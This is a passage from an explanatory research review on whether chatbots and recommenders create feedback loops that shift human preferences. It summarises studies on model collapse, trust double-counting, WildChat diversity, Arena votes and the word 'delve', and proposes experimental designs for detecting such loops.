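Wei and colleagues tested the theory on image generators, using a public collection of small pictures in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and frogs. In each of 20 rounds, a generator made 10,000 pictures, simulated users selected 5,000 of them, and the researchers trained the generator further. When users started out preferring airplanes and there was no reference data, airplanes rose from about 10% of the output to more than 95%. Cats took over in the same way when users started out preferring them. With 90% real pictures in the training data, all ten classes stayed close to equal whether users first preferred airplanes or cats.

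A second type of generator also moved towards airplanes, but more slowly. Its output reached 58 to 59% airplanes by the tenth round in three separate runs, and its pictures became blurry as training errors built up. For text, the researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on news stories about four topics. With users who preferred sports, sports stories made up more than 90% of the output by the tenth round. GPT-2 matched the theory less closely. Its mix of topics fluctuated from round to round, and was unbalanced even when it trained only on real stories split equally among the topics.

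The researchers also tried choosing the reference data deliberately. They wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to keep at least 8% of the output, and they set a much higher cost for collecting pictures of these four. When an even mix of all ten classes made up half the training data, each of the four fell short, with between 5.9% and 7.7% of the output. A mix designed to protect them kept each above 8% while making up only a third of the training data, and it cost about 7% more. An even mix could also meet the target at 80% of the training data, but it cost about 50% more than the designed mix.

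These experiments show little about what changing preferences add. The simulated users closed only 1% of the gap per round, so after 20 rounds their original taste still made up at least 82% of their current one. Users who wanted airplanes got airplanes, as they would have with fixed tastes. Wei and colleagues attribute the shift to the proportion of user-selected data, not to changes in preference. When they raised $\beta$ to 0.3, airplanes took over more slowly, because users' tastes first broadened towards the varied pictures they were seeing. None of the experiments reproduced a reversal like the one in the two-item case, where users end up with something they didn't originally prefer.

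### Counting the same evidence twice

A loop can also make people overconfident. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models one AI and $N-1$ people trying to estimate an unknown number. Everyone repeatedly takes noisy measurements. The people don't talk to each other, but they tell the AI their current estimates and how confident they are, and the AI combines these and reports back. Each person then treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already contains that person's own earlier estimate. The AI makes the same mistake with people's updated estimates, which already contain its earlier answer.

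Two numbers describe how much the parties trust each other. The AI multiplies each person's stated confidence by $\lambda_1$ before adding it to its own, and each person multiplies the AI's by $\lambda_2$. A unit of confidence that goes from the AI to all $N-1$ people and back again therefore returns as $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$ units. Qiu and colleagues proved that the outcome depends on whether this product exceeds 1:

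$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 = 1$$

Everyone's estimate converges to the truth at or below the threshold, but has zero probability of doing so above it. Above the threshold, recycled confidence grows exponentially, while confidence from new measurements grows only in proportion to their number, so the group never corrects the errors in its early measurements. All 15 simulated runs with a product of 1.1 settled on a false value.

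With $N = 101$, there are 100 people, so the group fails to find the truth when both trust levels exceed 0.1. If both are 0.11, the product is $100 \times 0.11 \times 0.11 = 1.21$, and a unit of early confidence grows almost 14,000-fold after 50 round trips. If both are 0.09, the product is 0.81 and the unit shrinks toward zero.

By this calculation, a chatbot with a billion users would pass the threshold even if they trusted it very little. The calculation assumes that the AI adds up its users' confidence and gives each user a weight that doesn't shrink as their number grows. If it averaged their confidence instead, so that $\lambda_1 = 1/(N-1)$, the threshold would become $\lambda_2 = 1$, and people would have to trust the AI more than themselves for the loop to amplify errors. Qiu and colleagues note that trust tends to fall as groups grow, and that a poll of 5 million people may sway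 a reader less than a talk with five friends.

The theorem also concerns beliefs that can be true or false, whereas preferences, such as how many bullet points people want in advice about sleep, have no correct answer to measure. Double counting can still occur with preferences. A developer that treats its users' ratings as independent evidence of what people like may be counting its own model's influence as confirmation.

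Qiu and colleagues then ran a simulation in which 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, played people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy played an expert who read all their opinions and reported a combined view. The simulated people revised their opinions according to how much the researchers had told them to trust the expert. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, opinions converged near one end of the scale.

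That fits the hypothesis, but it is strange that opinions finished at the ends of the scale. On the question of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg's legacy, the group began divided, with an average near the middle, and finished at about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. An expert that only averaged opinions would have left the group near 0.5. The way GPT-4.1-Nano summarises or revises opinions probably contributed to the shift, so the simulation is weak evidence about how people would behave. The study's separate analysis of real ChatGPT conversations doesn't test the threshold.

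### What has been measured

The sharpness of choice is the easiest quantity in these models to compare with data. Wei and colleagues set it to 5 in their main experiments, so two simulated users comparing an airplane with a cat would pick the same picture about 99% of the time. In the studies that Casper and colleagues list, agreement ranged from 63% to 77%, which corresponds to a sharpness of about 1.1 to 1.9. The comparison is rough, because real raters often judge answers of similar quality and don't all share the same taste. But the difference matters, because when Wei and colleagues lowered the sharpness to 1, the ten classes stayed close to balanced for all 20 rounds.

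Developers don't publish how much of their training data is output selected by users, but the share is certainly below 100% at the large laboratories. Total collapse onto one item is therefore a limiting case whose conditions no known chatbot meets. It is unknown whether the other data is enough to keep style and tone stable, particularly since some of it comes from earlier chatbots.

All these models also assume a single AI, while real users move between several, and each company's output can end up in the others' training data. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) studies such a system and finds that stronger selection by users doesn't necessarily bring an AI closer to their preferences, because the AIs also influence one another. An estimate for one chatbot might therefore not predict what happens to all of them together.

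Nobody has measured the trust levels in Qiu and colleagues' theorem for a real chatbot. Experiments with biased assistants show that people give an AI's opinion some weight, but the theorem also depends on how much weight the AI gives each user as the number of users grows.

We also lack an estimate of the adaptation rate $\beta$, and even its sign is uncertain. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people found warm chatbots less engaging over time but wanted AI companionship more. An estimate would have to cover a period as long as the gap between retrainings. It might also have to be precise, since in the two-item case $\beta = 0.06$ and $\beta = 0.07$ produce different winners.

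## Has a complete loop been observed?

No published study has followed a preference through the whole loop, from a deployed model's users to the behaviour of its successor. Studies of real conversations, votes, speech and video feeds have each covered part of it. Qiu and colleagues, who also developed the theory of double counting, make the boldest claim, describing their analysis of ChatGPT conversations as the first real-world evidence of a feedback loop between people and language models.

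### ChatGPT conversations before and after an update

Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, which contains 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over about a year. They reasoned that a loop would make the ideas in people's messages less varied, and that this loss of variety would speed up whenever a model version trained on newer human data replaced the old one.

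They had a language model extract about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations, then sorted these into a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broad groups near the root. Their main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion. To measure variety, they considered pairs of concepts drawn at random from people's messages and found the smallest group containing both. If $|T|$ is the size of the whole tree and $|T_{uv}|$ the size of that group, the diversity score is

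$$D = 1 - \frac{\log\big(\text{average of } |T|/|T_{uv}|\big)}{\log |T|}$$

The score is 1 if every pair is so unrelated that only the whole tree contains both concepts, and 0 if every message is about the same concept. In a tree of a million concepts, a score of 0.5 could mean that every pair falls within a group of 1,000, or that one pair in 1,000 is identical and all the others are unrelated. Identical pairs count so heavily in the average that a few people repeatedly asking about the same thing could lower the score a lot. Qiu and colleagues removed 97,809 conversations that looked automated because each began with the same words as more than 75 others. They also checked their results with other measures of diversity.

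Over the year, the diversity of moral, political and religious concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo. When Qiu and colleagues included all concepts, diversity fell for both models.

To study the updates, they used a regression kink design, which looks for a sudden change in the slope of a trend. Suppose diversity had been falling by 0.01 a month and started falling by 0.03 a month on the day the website switched to a new version. Gradual influences, such as ChatGPT's spread to new kinds of user, would not change the slope on that day. The main measure turned downwards at all three switches where the data allowed this test. At the switch to the 0125 version of GPT-3.5-turbo, though, only two of the six measures showed a statistically significant loss of diversity, and one changed in the opposite direction.

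Another analysis tracked the most active 1% of users to test whether individual users' messages became less varied after updates. All six estimates were negative, but only two were significant, and the estimate for the main measure was not (p = 0.07). The six estimates are also weaker evidence than six independent ones would be, because they come from overlapping sets of conversations.

The kink design can connect a change to the date of an update, but it can't show which feature of the new version caused it, because updates change many things at once. If a new version wrote better code and refused more political questions, people would bring it different questions, even if OpenAI had trained it on no user data. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why diversity dropped, and call the evidence preliminary.

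Topics are also a poor measure of preferences. Someone who stops asking ChatGPT about abortion may hold the same views on it as before, and may like the same kinds of answer. No one observed these users' messages entering a model's training data, either. Qiu and colleagues accept that OpenAI may not have trained on WildChat's conversations, and assume that it trained on similar ones. They measured a change in what people wrote about, inferred the influence link, and assumed the return link.

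### Stricter votes on unchanged models

Votes on pairs of answers are much closer to what a reward model learns from. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studies 1,260,967 votes on Arena from May 2023 to August 2024. Voters didn't know which models they were judging and could rate both answers as bad. The study includes only votes on models with fixed versions, so if votes on the same two models changed over time, the models probably weren't the cause.

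People judged the same models more harshly over time. For a given pair, the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1%, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 for a direct comparison, and the share rose in every one, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

A change in who was voting can't fully explain this. Among voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month, the same voter became harsher by an average of 1.90 points a month. (They identified voters by network address, which is an imperfect guide to who is voting.) Newcomers also arrived with higher standards. For each month later that people arrived, they were 1.25 points more likely to reject both answers in their first recorded vote. Adjusting for the prompts' language, subject and difficulty made little difference to the overall trend.

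Voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model about as often in August 2024 as in January. Chen and colleagues conclude that people had changed which answers they considered acceptable but not which of two answers they preferred.

If so, the effect on a successor depends on the kind of feedback its developer collects. A reward model trained only on which answer people preferred would have learned much the same ranking throughout 2024. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down records whether a user finds an answer good enough, so users might have approved of an answer in 2023 and disapproved of the same answer a year later.

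However, a steady ranking doesn't prove that tastes were steady. If voters had grown tired of lists, for example, the stronger model would have lost votes when only it wrote a list and gained votes when only its opponent did, and the average could have stayed flat. The vote records don't include the answers' text, so Chen and colleagues couldn't check for such shifts.

They didn't measure the influence link either. People plausibly expected more because they had used better chatbots, but the records don't show which other chatbots each voter had used. The average quality of Arena's models rose almost in a straight line over the period, so anything else that grew steadily would fit the votes equally well. Seeing a strong model in one comparison did not make people harsher in the next, which rules out a quick contrast effect but not a slow rise in expectations.

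Drift of this size would be undetectable in a small dataset. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of identical answers after three days, and they preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. To test training methods on changing preferences, researchers have sometimes had to create the change artificially. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) used a reward model to label existing answers for helpfulness before a chosen date and for safety after it.

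### The rise and fall of "delve"

Researchers have studied more of the loop for words that ChatGPT became known for overusing, such as "delve", "intricate" and "meticulous". The loop would be complete if raters' preferences led the model to overuse these words, and its output then led the next raters to prefer them.

*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) examines why language models overuse certain words. The researchers had two versions of Llama 3.2, one with preference training and one without, continue 9,853 medical abstracts written in 2020. The version with preference training used "nuanced" 51 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the other version, and "underscore" 125 times, compared with 4. The two versions also differ in other training, so this alone doesn't show that raters were responsible.

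Juzek and Ward then recruited 400 people, mostly from African countries because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. Each person compared pairs of abstracts on the same subject, one with many of the favoured words and one with few. After the researchers excluded careless participants, the version with more of the words won 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 ratings. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that is a score gap of only about 0.1. The researchers suggest that training amplified this slight preference into conspicuous overuse of the words.

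The raters were not the people whose choices trained Llama, and ChatGPT had already been popular for some time. The raters' liking for these words might be the original cause of the models' overuse of them or partly a result of it. Nearly all the words known for overuse had been growing more common before ChatGPT, which fits the first explanation.

There is better evidence that chatbots affect the words people use. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, analysed 824,634 podcast episodes, using only unscripted conversation because a script could contain text pasted from ChatGPT. They estimated how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT by combining the trends of words that ChatGPT doesn't favour and that had followed a similar trend to "delve" before its release. Between 13 and 18 months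 after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology episodes than expected. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common.

They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot which of two words to use for each object, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. When asked to choose between the two words, they picked the chatbot's in 63% of cases. Only 15 people had noticed the pattern.

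This is strong evidence of an influence on word choice, at least over a few minutes. But a developer collects judgements of a chatbot's answers, and people who have started saying "mug" may not care which word a chatbot uses.

The use of "delve", "intricate" and similar words, which had been rising, began to fall in April 2024, just after researchers had publicly identified them as signs of ChatGPT. Geng and Trotta (2025) found this in *Human-LLM Coevolution* by counting words in the abstracts of about 1.3 million research papers. "Significant", which ChatGPT also favours but few readers would find suspicious, kept becoming more common. Geng and Trotta think that authors were avoiding the suspect words, since the fall began before OpenAI released its next model, GPT-4o, in May.

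Most of ChatGPT's vocabulary has not declined in the same way. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) reports that use of AI-associated terms grew sharply across scholarly databases, often by more than 3,000% in scientific and technical fields. Papers also increasingly contained several of these terms. Writers may therefore be avoiding only the words that became notorious.

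Use of "delve" in podcasts peaked around mid-2024, then fell below the level Yakura and colleagues would have expected without ChatGPT. In their sample from all kinds of podcast, it ended up about 35% below that level, with a plausible range of 7% to 57%. The fall could be counterperformative if ChatGPT's overuse made people dislike a word that its reward model favoured.

Another possible explanation for the fall is that users were still copying the chatbot. Newer versions of GPT use "delve" less than people do when they edit text, so the chatbot may have influenced the fall as well as the earlier rise. Counts of spoken words cannot show whether speakers use "delve" less because they have come to dislike it or because they no longer hear it.

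No study has shown that exposure to chatbots made later raters prefer answers containing overused words such as "delve", and two experiments hint at the opposite. In Juzek and Ward's *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), participants in India compared abstracts with and without these words. They showed no significant preference overall, but when "delve" was in the opening sentence, they chose the version without the words about 58% of the time. In Juzek and Ward's later experiment, participants chose the favoured version 54.5% of the time in pairs where it did not contain "nuanced", but only 46.6% of the time where it did.

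The researchers separated both groups of abstracts after planning their experiments, so these results need confirmation. They also asked each group of raters only once, so someone who dislikes "delve" now may have already disliked it in 2021.

Juzek and Ward suggested in 2024 that awareness of such words might influence later rounds of RLHF. If it did, we would expect GPT-5 to favor "delve" less, as it does. But OpenAI had already acknowledged that its models overused certain words, and it may have corrected this by instructing raters or changing the training data. Unless OpenAI discloses what it did, we can't infer from the model's change of vocabulary whether raters' preferences had changed.

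### Recommenders

Recommender systems routinely train on their users' behaviour, so their return link is much less speculative. But much of the work on their feedback loops has relied on simulation or theory, including the earlier studies discussed in *Breaking the Loop* (2026). *Breaking the Loop* itself compares ways to interrupt such a loop on YouTube Music's home page.

The best field evidence comes from *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026). It examines a campaign that went wrong, in which one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to get people to stop watching late at night. For about a week in 2022, the platform boosted the chance that short videos of celebrities telling viewers to go to sleep would appear between 1 and 5 a.m. It applied the boost to randomly chosen users and switched it off for each of them once a reminder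 had appeared in their feed. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

About 18% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the second. The first group spent 14.75% more time on the app late at night than the second. Eight weeks after the campaign, the difference was still 3.6%.

Their feeds also changed during those eight weeks. The share of recommended videos about games was about 4% larger than in the comparison group, and the share about books was 2.4% smaller. These shifts are small, since games accounted for only 3.9% of recommendations to begin with. Luo and colleagues believe that the recommender had been showing some people too little celebrity content. In their view, when these people responded to the reminders, the recommender learned that they liked such videos and began to recommend more of them, along with others popular among the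 same viewers.

Random assignment makes it clear that a brief change in recommendations affected both what people did and what the platform showed them weeks later. Luo and colleagues can only infer that the recommender learned from this behavior, because they saw the feeds but not the recommender's updates. Celebrity videos gained less than games, with a share only 0.6% larger after the campaign, which fits their account poorly. The recommender also uses the time of day, so some of the change in the feed could have come from people watching at later hours.

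Even by Luo and colleagues' interpretation, this was not a complete loop in preferences. They think the campaign revealed tastes that people already had, so it changed the recommender's estimate of its users but not the users' preferences. The recommender also differs from a chatbot in that it could adjust each person's feed within days, whereas a chatbot's successor arrives after months and usually learns from everyone's feedback together.

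Experiments that looked directly for changed attitudes have found little. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built an imitation of YouTube and varied how partisan its recommendations were. Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, more partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect on political attitudes. Participants watched for an average of only 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of years of use.

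Other studies question whether recommenders push people in one direction. Brown (2024), in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, reports on research suggesting that someone who followed YouTube's recommendations at random would see less radical content than users typically choose for themselves. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) found that TikTok users like change and that their interests never settle.

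Users may also tire of repetition. *CIRS* (2022) describes a week of viewing by 7,176 people on Kuaishou, a Chinese video app. Their satisfaction fell as the recommender showed them more similar videos. In the two-item example, this kind of boredom kept either item from taking over.

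## How could a loop be detected?

To detect a complete loop, researchers would have to show that a deployed model changed people's preferences, that the changed preferences entered a successor's training, and that the successor behaves differently because of them.

Five designs could together cover all three steps. They are still proposals, since nobody has published a full version of any of them for a chatbot, but researchers have used their component methods on smaller questions or other products.

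| Design | What it could establish | Who could run it | Carried out so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| New raters judge the same pairs of answers each year | Whether preferences have moved | Anyone who can pay raters | Only something close: Chen and colleagues' study of votes on unchanged models |
| Exposed and unexposed raters judge the same pairs at two dates | Whether preferences moved more among users | Survey researchers, or developers with usage records | No |
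| People use randomly assigned versions for months, then judge the same pairs | Whether the model caused the change | Developers, or outside researchers on a smaller scale | In part: Kirk and colleagues assigned versions for a month, but participants never compared a common set of answers |
| Old and new reward models predict old and new human choices | Whether people moved towards the model or the model towards people | Developers, who hold the old models | No |
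| Developers train successors with and without preferences from after the release | Whether the change affects the next model | Developers, or academics using small open models | Only with simulated users |

### Judging the same answers again

Before a release, a developer or an outside group could save several hundred pairs of answers, along with the instructions, screen layout and time limit that raters had. Each year it would recruit new raters in the same way and have them judge the same pairs. Because the answers and instructions would stay the same, they could not be the cause of any change in the judgments. New raters are better for this than returning ones, who may remember the pairs or improve with practice.

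Some pairs should differ in something other than formatting, such as whether a date is correct. Suppose the formatted answer's win rate rises from 60% to 73%, which multiplies its Bradley–Terry score gap by 2.5. If raters have only become more consistent, the gap between correct and incorrect answers should grow by the same factor, so a correct answer that used to win 69% of the time would now win 88%. If it still wins 69% of the time, greater consistency does not explain the formatted answer's rise.

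The same recruitment method can bring in different people over time. A website that supplied mostly students in 2024 may supply mostly professional annotators in 2026, so the group would need quotas for age, occupation and experience. Answers also go out of date. A recommendation for a 2024 phone will look worse in 2026, whatever people think of how the answer is laid out. The pairs of answers have to stay secret, because later chatbots might otherwise be trained on them. Raters should also work under supervision, so that they can't ask a chatbot to choose.

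Even a perfect version of this design measures only the total change. Like MacKenzie's before-and-after test for option prices, it can't separate the model's influence from drift from other causes.

### Comparing users with non-users

A comparison group can help detect a loop. In a hypothetical example, raters choose between a chatbot's favoured style and a plainer one, before the chatbot's release and again a year later. Raters who use the chatbot during that year are the exposed group, and the rest are the comparison group.

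| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed raters choosing the favoured style | 55% | 61% | +6 points |
| Unexposed raters choosing the favoured style | 54% | 57% | +3 points |

If the exposed raters would otherwise have changed as much as the unexposed ones, the chatbot accounts for the remaining 3 points. Economists call this method difference in differences. With 5,000 independent choices behind each of the four percentages, the standard error is

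$$\sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45 + 0.61 \times 0.39 + 0.54 \times 0.46 + 0.57 \times 0.43}{5{,}000}} \approx 0.014$$

or 1.4 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 5.7 points, which just excludes zero. A study of this size would miss a real 3-point effect more than 40% of the time.

The calculation treats all 20,000 choices as independent, but they probably aren't. If each rater judges 50 pairs, 5,000 choices come from only 100 people. Someone who likes lists will keep choosing them, so that person's fiftieth choice adds less information than a new person's first. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two choices by the same person and $m$ is the number of choices each person makes, the variance grows by a factor of

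$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With $m = 50$ and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 3.45 and the standard error rises to 2.6 points. The interval runs from about −2 to 8, so the same 3-point difference could easily be due to chance. Restoring the original precision would take 345 raters for each percentage instead of 100. Following the same people across dates would cancel some of their stable differences in taste, but would bring back the problem of practice.

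Spillover also weakens the comparison, because people who never use a chatbot still read emails and reports that others wrote with one. Suppose tastes would have moved by 1 point anyway, using the chatbot adds 5 points, and reading colleagues' chatbot-written reports adds 2 points for non-users. Exposed raters then move by 6 points and unexposed raters by 3, as in the table. The comparison shows an effect of 3 points, but the true effect on users is 5. If spillover were as strong as direct use, the comparison would show no effect.

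People also choose whether to use a chatbot. If an employer introduces chatbots and bulleted memos in the same year, the memos might explain all 3 points. Judgements from two or more dates before the release would help show whether future users' tastes were already changing faster than other people's. It is too late to collect these for chatbots in general, but not for a new version or feature. Office workers who have never used a chatbot are also becoming rare and may be unusual in other ways, so comparing heavy users with light ones may be more practical.

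### Assigning versions at random

Random assignment deals with both self-selection and exogenous drift. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, provide a simple way to see why. They describe the data at time $t$, while model $\theta$ is in use, as a mixture:

$$\mathcal{D}_t(\theta) = (1-\alpha_t)\,\mathcal{D}(\theta) + \alpha_t P_t$$

Here $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the part of the data that responds to the model, $P_t$ is the part that changes for outside reasons, and $\alpha_t$ is the outside part's share of the data. A single observation can't separate them. If 58% of choices favour lists, the two parts could be equal in size, with 66% favouring lists in the responsive part and 50% in the outside part. The outside part could also make up 80% of the data, with 60% favouring lists there and 50% in the responsive part.

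Suppose a developer randomly assigns similar people to models $\theta$ and $\theta'$ over the same period. Subtracting one group's data from the other's removes the outside part, because it is the same in both:

$$\mathcal{D}_t(\theta) - \mathcal{D}_t(\theta') = (1-\alpha_t)\big[\mathcal{D}(\theta) - \mathcal{D}(\theta')\big]$$

Lee and Zrnic study retraining but do not propose a test for influence. They prove that if at least half the data never responds to the model, people's reactions can be twice as strong before the usual guarantee of stability fails. The stable model still moves as $P_t$ changes. A developer therefore can't conclude from smooth retraining that its model has little influence.

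In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) propose a test that randomly assigns predictions to cases and checks whether the outcomes differ. Comparing outcomes under a model's own predictions would be misleading, because a good model gives different predictions to people who already differ. For example, if a chatbot wrote lists mainly for people who liked them, the people who got lists would like them more than others did, even if the chatbot had influenced nobody.

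They also derived a formula for the number of cases needed in each group. If the outcome occurs at rates $p_0$ and $p_1$ in the two groups, the number is

$$N = 3.84 \times \frac{2(p_0+p_1) - (p_0+p_1)^2}{2(p_0-p_1)^2}$$

for the usual 5% significance threshold. To distinguish 57% from 60%, the formula gives about 2,070 people per group, each making one choice. Distinguishing 57% from 58% takes about 18,800. At these sizes the expected result only just reaches the threshold, so roughly half of such studies would miss the effect. Catching the 3-point difference 80% of the time takes about 4,200 people per group.

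Gower-Winter and Krempl tried their test on data from ZOZOTOWN, an online fashion shop that had placed some recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of a page. Position affected clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014) but had no detectable effect in the women's. The test found the effect in only 52% of random samples of 100,000 from the men's data, because the effect was tiny and clicks were very rare. In samples of 1,000, it found the effect 5% of the time with the ordinary data and 23% of the time when clicks and non-clicks were equally common. Choices between two answers, which often split fairly evenly, should therefore be more informative than rare events such as a thumbs-up.

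Developers already try out new versions of a model on some of their users. To test for a change in taste, they would have to extend the trial to several months and then have users of the old and new versions judge the same pairs of answers, without knowing which model wrote each one. Kirk and colleagues' trial would only have needed to add one such judging session at the end.

Some people will quit a version they dislike, and comparing only those who stay would bring self-selection back. The analysis therefore has to include everyone the researchers assigned, which means paying people who quit to return for the final session. Participants may also use other chatbots, which would make the groups more alike. The trial also measures only the difference between versions, so if both write lists equally often, it will show no difference even if both are changing people's tastes.

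People may also have finished reacting to a model before a study begins. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues encountered this problem with the method in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024). The method forces a model's predictions into a pattern and reverses the pattern at regular intervals. If cases become more common wherever the forced prediction encourages them, the predictions are probably responsible. Ordinary drift detectors can detect a change but not whether the model caused it.

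In simulations, the method usually found strong effects, with false alarms in at most 20% of runs. It did worse when an ordinary model handled more of the cases, because the population soon adapted to that model and stopped changing. The researchers had no real data in which a model was known to have caused drift. Their result still suggests a way to test a chatbot that has written lists for three years. Waiting for further change may reveal nothing, so the developer could switch some users to plain answers and see whether their taste for lists fades.

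Researchers also need test data in which they know the cause of every change. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) introduces a program that simulates such data, and reports that changes with different causes leave different patterns. One kind of change alters what people observe without altering any causal effect. Suppose office workers use chatbots more than other people and also like lists more. If office workers make up a growing share of raters, the correlation between using chatbots and liking lists can change even if chatbots have no effect on anyone's taste. A detector that flagged a feedback loop in such simulated data would be unsuitable for use on real data.

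### What outsiders can measure

Researchers outside a company can't assign its users to versions, but they can sometimes change what people see on their own screens. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt did this with search engines to measure performative power, a concept that Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner introduced in *Performative Power* (2022). It is the largest average change in people's outcomes that a company could cause by switching from its present action to another one:

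$$\text{PP} = \sup_{a \in \mathcal{A}}\ \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert z_{a_0}(q) - z_{a}(q)\big\rVert_1$$

Here $a_0$ is the present action, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of alternatives, $Q$ is the population, and $z_a(q)$ is the outcome for member $q$ under action $a$. The symbol $\sup$ means that the formula takes the largest effect among the alternatives. Testing only a few alternatives gives a lower bound, because an untested one might have a larger effect. The 2022 paper applied this to an earlier study of search advertising, in which moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per display, or about 21% of the second slot's click rate.

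In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. In *An Engine Not a Camera* (2024), Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt measured how much such rearrangements affect what people click. They wrote a browser extension called Powermeter, which 85 people installed. Whenever a participant searched on Google or Bing, the extension randomly chose an arrangement, such as the normal page or one with the top two results swapped. It made the change in about 40 milliseconds, before the page appeared, and recorded which result the person clicked.

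Over five months the extension recorded 56,971 clicks. The researchers discarded clicks from each person's first four days, in case people behaved differently while they were still aware of the study, and removed pages that the extension couldn't reliably rearrange. This left 45,625 clicks, nearly 99% of them on Google.

| Change to the Google page | Effect on clicks for the normally top result |
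|---|---|
| Swap the first and second results | From 43% to 24% |
| Swap the first and third results | Down 27 percentage points, or 63% |
| Swap the first and second results and add advertisements and shopping boxes | Down 66%, on searches where Google normally shows a shopping box |

Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average. If a search engine ranked results only by clicks, its click data could therefore support almost any order the engine had chosen. But Google's usual top result received more clicks in first place than other results did there, so position wasn't the only factor.

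The experiment measured where people clicked and did not test whether their preferences had changed. The researchers had to assume that seeing a rearranged page didn't affect a person's later searches, because each participant switched between arrangements from one search to the next. A preference loop depends on lasting effects, so an experiment to detect one would have to give each person the same treatment for months.

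A browser extension could help detect a loop by removing headings and bullet points from chatbot answers for a randomly chosen half of its users. Both halves would later judge the same pairs of answers. This is a proposal, but recruitment looks feasible. The survey company YouGov contacted a representative sample of 2,000 US residents for *Market or Markets?* (2024), a study of Google's market share, and 926 of them completed a survey and installed a browser extension. An extension would not change what people see in a phone app, and a list with its bullets removed may read worse than text originally written as a paragraph.

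### When nobody can randomise

Outside events can sometimes do part of the work of random assignment. Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, worked out when an observer could measure a platform's effect on its users from records alone. In their model, $x_t$ is what users consume, $u_t$ is what the platform does and $\xi_t$ is an outside shock:

$$x_t = f(x_{t-1}) + g(u_{t-1}) + \xi_t, \qquad u_t = h(x_t) + r(u_{t-1})$$

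The observer wants to know $g$, the platform's effect, but a recommender may always respond to the same behaviour in the same way. If everyone who watches cryptocurrency videos gets more of them, the records don't show what those viewers would have watched after different recommendations.

Cheng and colleagues proved that shocks in two successive periods are enough, provided the platform responds to them, and that a single shock generally isn't. Suppose a jump in the price of Bitcoin leads people to watch cryptocurrency videos one week, and other news changes what they watch the next. The second week's recommendations still partly reflect what people watched in the first. An observer can therefore find people with the same current behaviour but different recommendations, and compare what they watch afterwards.

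The method assumes that only the recent past matters. Cheng and colleagues examined this assumption using US avocado sales from 2015 to 2018, treating the price as the platform's action. When they adjusted for demand in one earlier period, the data contained enough comparisons, and purchases were about 17% higher at low prices than at high ones. When they adjusted for nine earlier periods, about a quarter of the cases had no high-price comparison, so they couldn't calculate the effect.

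Chatbots fit this model poorly, because successors arrive months apart and taste may depend on years of use. Researchers could instead use the dates of model updates, as Qiu and colleagues did in their WildChat study. A developer could make these dates much more informative by releasing a new version first in randomly chosen regions and changing only one aspect of its style. Assigning whole regions would also reduce spillover, since people mostly work with others nearby.

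### Old models and new choices

The frozen-model test checks whether an old reward model predicts people's choices better after its release than before. The test is more informative with reward models and choices from several dates. In this invented example, three reward models predict people's choices between the same pairs of answers in three different years.

| Reward model trained on choices from | Accuracy on 2024 choices | Accuracy on 2025 choices | Accuracy on 2026 choices |
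|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 70% | 72% | 74% |
| 2025 | 69% | 73% | 75% |
| 2026 | 67% | 72% | 77% |

Accuracy rises by 7 points from the top left of the table to the bottom right. Four of those points come from people's choices moving towards the predictions of the unchanged 2024 model, and the other three come from refitting.

The 2024 choices help rule out greater consistency as the explanation. If people had only become more consistent, they would still prefer the same answer in each pair. A model trained on their newer, less noisy choices should then predict the 2024 choices at least as well as the old model. In the table, the newer model does worse, which suggests that people now prefer a different answer in some pairs.

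That inference holds only if the developer built all three models in the same way, because a larger network or a new training method could also change accuracy. The developer could avoid this problem by training one type of network on each year's choices. It would also have to keep the test pairs out of all the training data.

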